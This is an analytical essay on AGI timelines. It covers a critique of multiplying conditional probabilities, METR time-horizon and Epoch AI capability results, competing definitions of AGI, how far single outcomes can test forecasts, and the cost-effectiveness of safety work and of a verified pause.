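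Suppose the next twenty years will bring either an AI boom or a slump, with equal probability, and each of ten conditions has a 90% chance of being met in a boom and a 30% chance in a slump. The chance that all ten are met is about 17%, because they have a 35% chance of all being met in a boom. Each condition has a 60% chance overall, but multiplying ten of those gives only 0.6%, because it ignores that the conditions tend to be met together. Someone who correctly estimates the conditions in order will raise the estimate each time, since each condition met makes a boom more likely. The second condition has a 75% chance once the first is met, and the third has an 84% chance once both are.

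Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that a method like theirs "is almost fated to produce low odds," but said they had allowed for the connections between the conditions. They assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than ours does. They also thought such a world would face more regulation and a greater risk of war, which lowers the overall probability. They kept the conditions general to avoid excluding unexpected routes to AGI.

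That is a reasonable defense, though it's hard to know whether they adjusted enough. A big success on one condition can also make up for a failure on another. For example, much more efficient algorithms would reduce the need for chips, and the cost estimate only partly accounts for this.

Most of the gap between 0.4% and other people's forecasts probably comes from the definition. An AGI that can do most intellectual work at any price doesn't need low running costs, robots or a huge increase in chips. If we leave out those three conditions, the remaining seven multiply to about 9% by 2043. (This is rough, because some of the later estimates assume that the earlier conditions hold.)

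Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also pointed out that some disasters would require AI to do something extraordinary only once, in which case its hourly cost wouldn't matter. They agreed that AGI might threaten humanity's existence and was already worth worrying about. So two of the best-known skeptics about transformative AGI by 2043 accepted much of the case for preparing.

Events since 2023 bear most directly on the first three conditions. The cost condition had the lowest probability because they estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. But AI now does a lot of skilled work with far less computing than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens (pieces of words) that it writes, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. At that price, $25 buys 625,000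 tokens, or several hundred thousand words. Long tasks also require the model to read a great deal, which costs extra, but an hour's worth of the work it does well probably costs less than $25.

If we raise the cost condition from 16% to 80%, the total rises from 0.4% to 2%. If we also raise the algorithms condition to 95% and the learning condition to 80%, it rises to 6%. Even if all three were certain, the total would be only 10%, because the conditions about robots, chips and politics would still be uncertain. The regulation condition may even look less likely to be met than in 2023, now that the head of a leading lab wants laws to limit the speed of progress.

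### What AI can do now

METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimization they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Another year of doubling at that rate would raise 27 hours to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

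*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis tested, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling of the horizon needn't mean that AI is improving steadily.

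Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, may have been about right in January 2026, when her median guess was that the longest horizon would grow from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts felt much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original guess, but the comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks by then.

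AI does worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI's tests were closer to ordinary employment, because they used work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In February one of its researchers tested AI on his own tasks, and it failed all of them. In October *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65% on average. The next month *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and Fable 5.2 scored 82%. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of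 its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a serious fault when a model has to judge whether its work is finished.

Ramez Naam thinks this kind of gap makes the popular forecasts badly wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published for research work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

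A factor of 33 is only five doublings, so if horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the extrapolated level about 18 months late. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. The delay may therefore be getting longer, although four months is a short time to judge by.

### Whether AGI has arrived

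People who disagree about whether AGI is here often agree about what the models can do. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the word's meaning has changed since it came into use outside technical papers. The table applies the definitions mentioned so far.

| Definition | Has it arrived? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| General as opposed to narrow: one system that can do many different kinds of task | Yes | The same model writes software, proves theorems and holds a conversation |
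| Does most intellectual work at least as well as people | Not quite | It often does when the answer is checkable, but falls short at work that needs judgment |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No | The best model still fell short of Epoch AI's standard on every task |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's: beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | One occupation where AI falls short is enough to fail it |
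| Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No | Every task includes physical ones |

Legg used the first meaning in 2010 when he predicted small AGIs within the decade, and his prediction came true later than he expected. The argument has used the second meaning throughout, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it has been met. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI," meaning it is far better than people at some things and worse at others.

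AI could become very dangerous before it passes all the tests on any one of these lists. For example, a system might be excellent at AI research but still bad at putting away dishes.

### Forecasts for the next few years

The heads of the leading labs, whose companies need investors to believe them, have predicted AGI within a few years. In January 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident that it knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei expected very powerful AI within two or three years, and Demis Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Those periods end between 2027 and 2030, so neither forecast has failed yet.

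Some outside forecasters expect it as soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave the AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

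They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away.

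The published report gives only limited support for this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up would be much less surprising. METR also tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Anthropic's newest model, before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research (METR, 2026).

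Toby Ord's median for transformative AI is still 2038. He told Wiblin that he means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. He expects a delay between AI becoming extremely intelligent and becoming transformative. He compares such an extremely intelligent AI to a brilliant new graduate who could get an entry-level job anywhere but couldn't yet run Apple. Learning to do senior jobs might take it between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. But Ord also said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

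The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI later still, giving it a roughly 20% chance by 2039 on the panel's strict definition. One persistent critic of short timelines puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. Forecasts from well-informed people therefore range from about even odds within 13 months to a mid-century date, and only the most confident skeptics give a probability low enough to reject step 1.

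### What one outcome can show

Events may do little to settle an argument like this. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within a certain ten years and another gives it 0.1%. If AGI arrives, the evidence favors the first forecaster by 100 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favors the second by only 1.11 to 1, because the second gave that outcome a 99.9% chance and the first gave it 90%.

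Someone who trusted the two forecasters equally at the start should be 99% confident in the first if AGI comes, and 53% confident in the second, the skeptic, if it doesn't. About 22 such forecasts, all about unrelated events, would have to fail before the failures alone favored the skeptic by ten to one. If each forecast covered ten years and they came one after another, that would take about 220 years.

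A forecast of 1% is even harder to test. If AGI doesn't arrive, the evidence favors a forecast of 0.1% over one of 1% by only 1.009 to 1.

Four forecasts gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by dates that have now passed without it: Legg's for 2018, Musk's for about 2019, the one for 2022 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and the one for 2025 in the survey by Grace and colleagues. This favors someone who said 0.1% each time over someone who said 10% by at most about 1.5 to 1. The actual ratio is smaller because the forecasts were largely about the same event, and if AGI had not arrived by 2025, it had not arrived by 2018 either.

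Progress since 2016 is more informative than the absence of AGI. Suppose, using invented figures, that the 10% forecaster of 2016 would have given a 30% chance to AI doing day-long software tasks by 2026, and the 0.1% forecaster would have given 2%. The arrival of such AI favors the first forecaster by 15 to 1, which far outweighs the 1.11 to 1 that the second gained because AGI didn't arrive. This comparison works only if both forecasters wrote down their expectations beforehand. Otherwise the skeptic can say that software was always going to be easy, and the enthusiast can count every new product as a sign of AGI.

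Hindsight will also distort judgments of the founders' forecasts. If AGI arrives in 2028, Legg will seem unusually prescient, because in 2011 he gave a 50% chance of AGI by then. But the median answer in Alexander Kruel's interviews was 2035. When enough people pick dates spread over several decades, someone will be close whenever AGI arrives.

We also know what Legg and Altman expected because their companies became famous. Hardly anyone remembers the AGI projects that failed. If 100 labs started with a small chance and one succeeded, their founders' chances averaged 1%; if 1,000 started, the average was 0.1%. Altman remembers OpenAI having only a small chance of success, but we can't tell how small, because nobody has kept a list of the labs that started. A lab's commercial success also doesn't show that founding it made AGI safer.

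### When the chance is no longer small

If AGI has a 10% or 50% chance of arriving within ten years, people don't need a theory of small probabilities to take it seriously, since they evacuate for hurricanes at lower odds. The table repeats the hypothetical calculation of what a $1 billion safety program costs per life saved and adds these higher chances.

| Chance of AGI in ten years | Program cuts the risk by 1 in 100 | By 1 in 10,000 | By 1 in 1,000,000 |
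|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,250 | $125,000 | $12.5 million |
| 10% | $125 | $12,500 | $1.25 million |
| 50% | $25 | $2,500 | $250,000 |

Raising the chance from 1% to 50% makes the program's expected benefit 50 times as large. That benefit also varies by a factor of 10,000 depending on how much the program cuts the risk, and we know no more about that than before. Once the chance is 50%, better forecasts can't add much, because even certainty would only double the value of the work. The case for the work then depends almost entirely on step 3, whether the work helps.

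The same goes for the single researcher with a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a disaster if AGI comes. When the chance of AGI rises from 1% to 50%, the expected number of lives saved rises from eight to 400. Saving 400 people with malaria nets would cost about $1.65 million, so the career now compares very well with donating. But the researcher's chance of preventing a disaster is still only 1 in 20 million, and someone who ignores chances that small will ignore this one however likely AGI becomes.

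More people also join the field as AGI looks more likely. Under Owen Cotton-Barratt's rule, the value of one more researcher is proportional to the chance of AGI divided by the number already in the field. If the chance rises from 1% to 50% while the field grows from 100 people to 5,000, that value stays the same. Someone deciding whether to join therefore needs to know which problems are still short of people, as well as how likely AGI is.

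Drastic measures also become easier to defend. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, or at least slow down sharply, followed by an international agreement. With a 1% chance of AGI in ten years, stopping the leading labs would mean giving up a lot of useful technology to avoid a danger that probably wouldn't have come for decades. If their forecast for 2027 is even roughly right, a pause would mean giving up just as much to avoid a much closer danger.

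Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a pause suggests that development will restart automatically, while under a moratorium somebody has to make the case for lifting it. Either would need the United States and China to check on each other. Ord complains that many people call this impossible after thinking about it for less than a day. He says that when the two sides in the Cold War agreed to get rid of bombers, somebody worked out that they could saw the planes in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Possible methods for AI include physical inspections and chips that report their location. People can start finding out now whether any of these would work, without waiting to see whose forecast was right.
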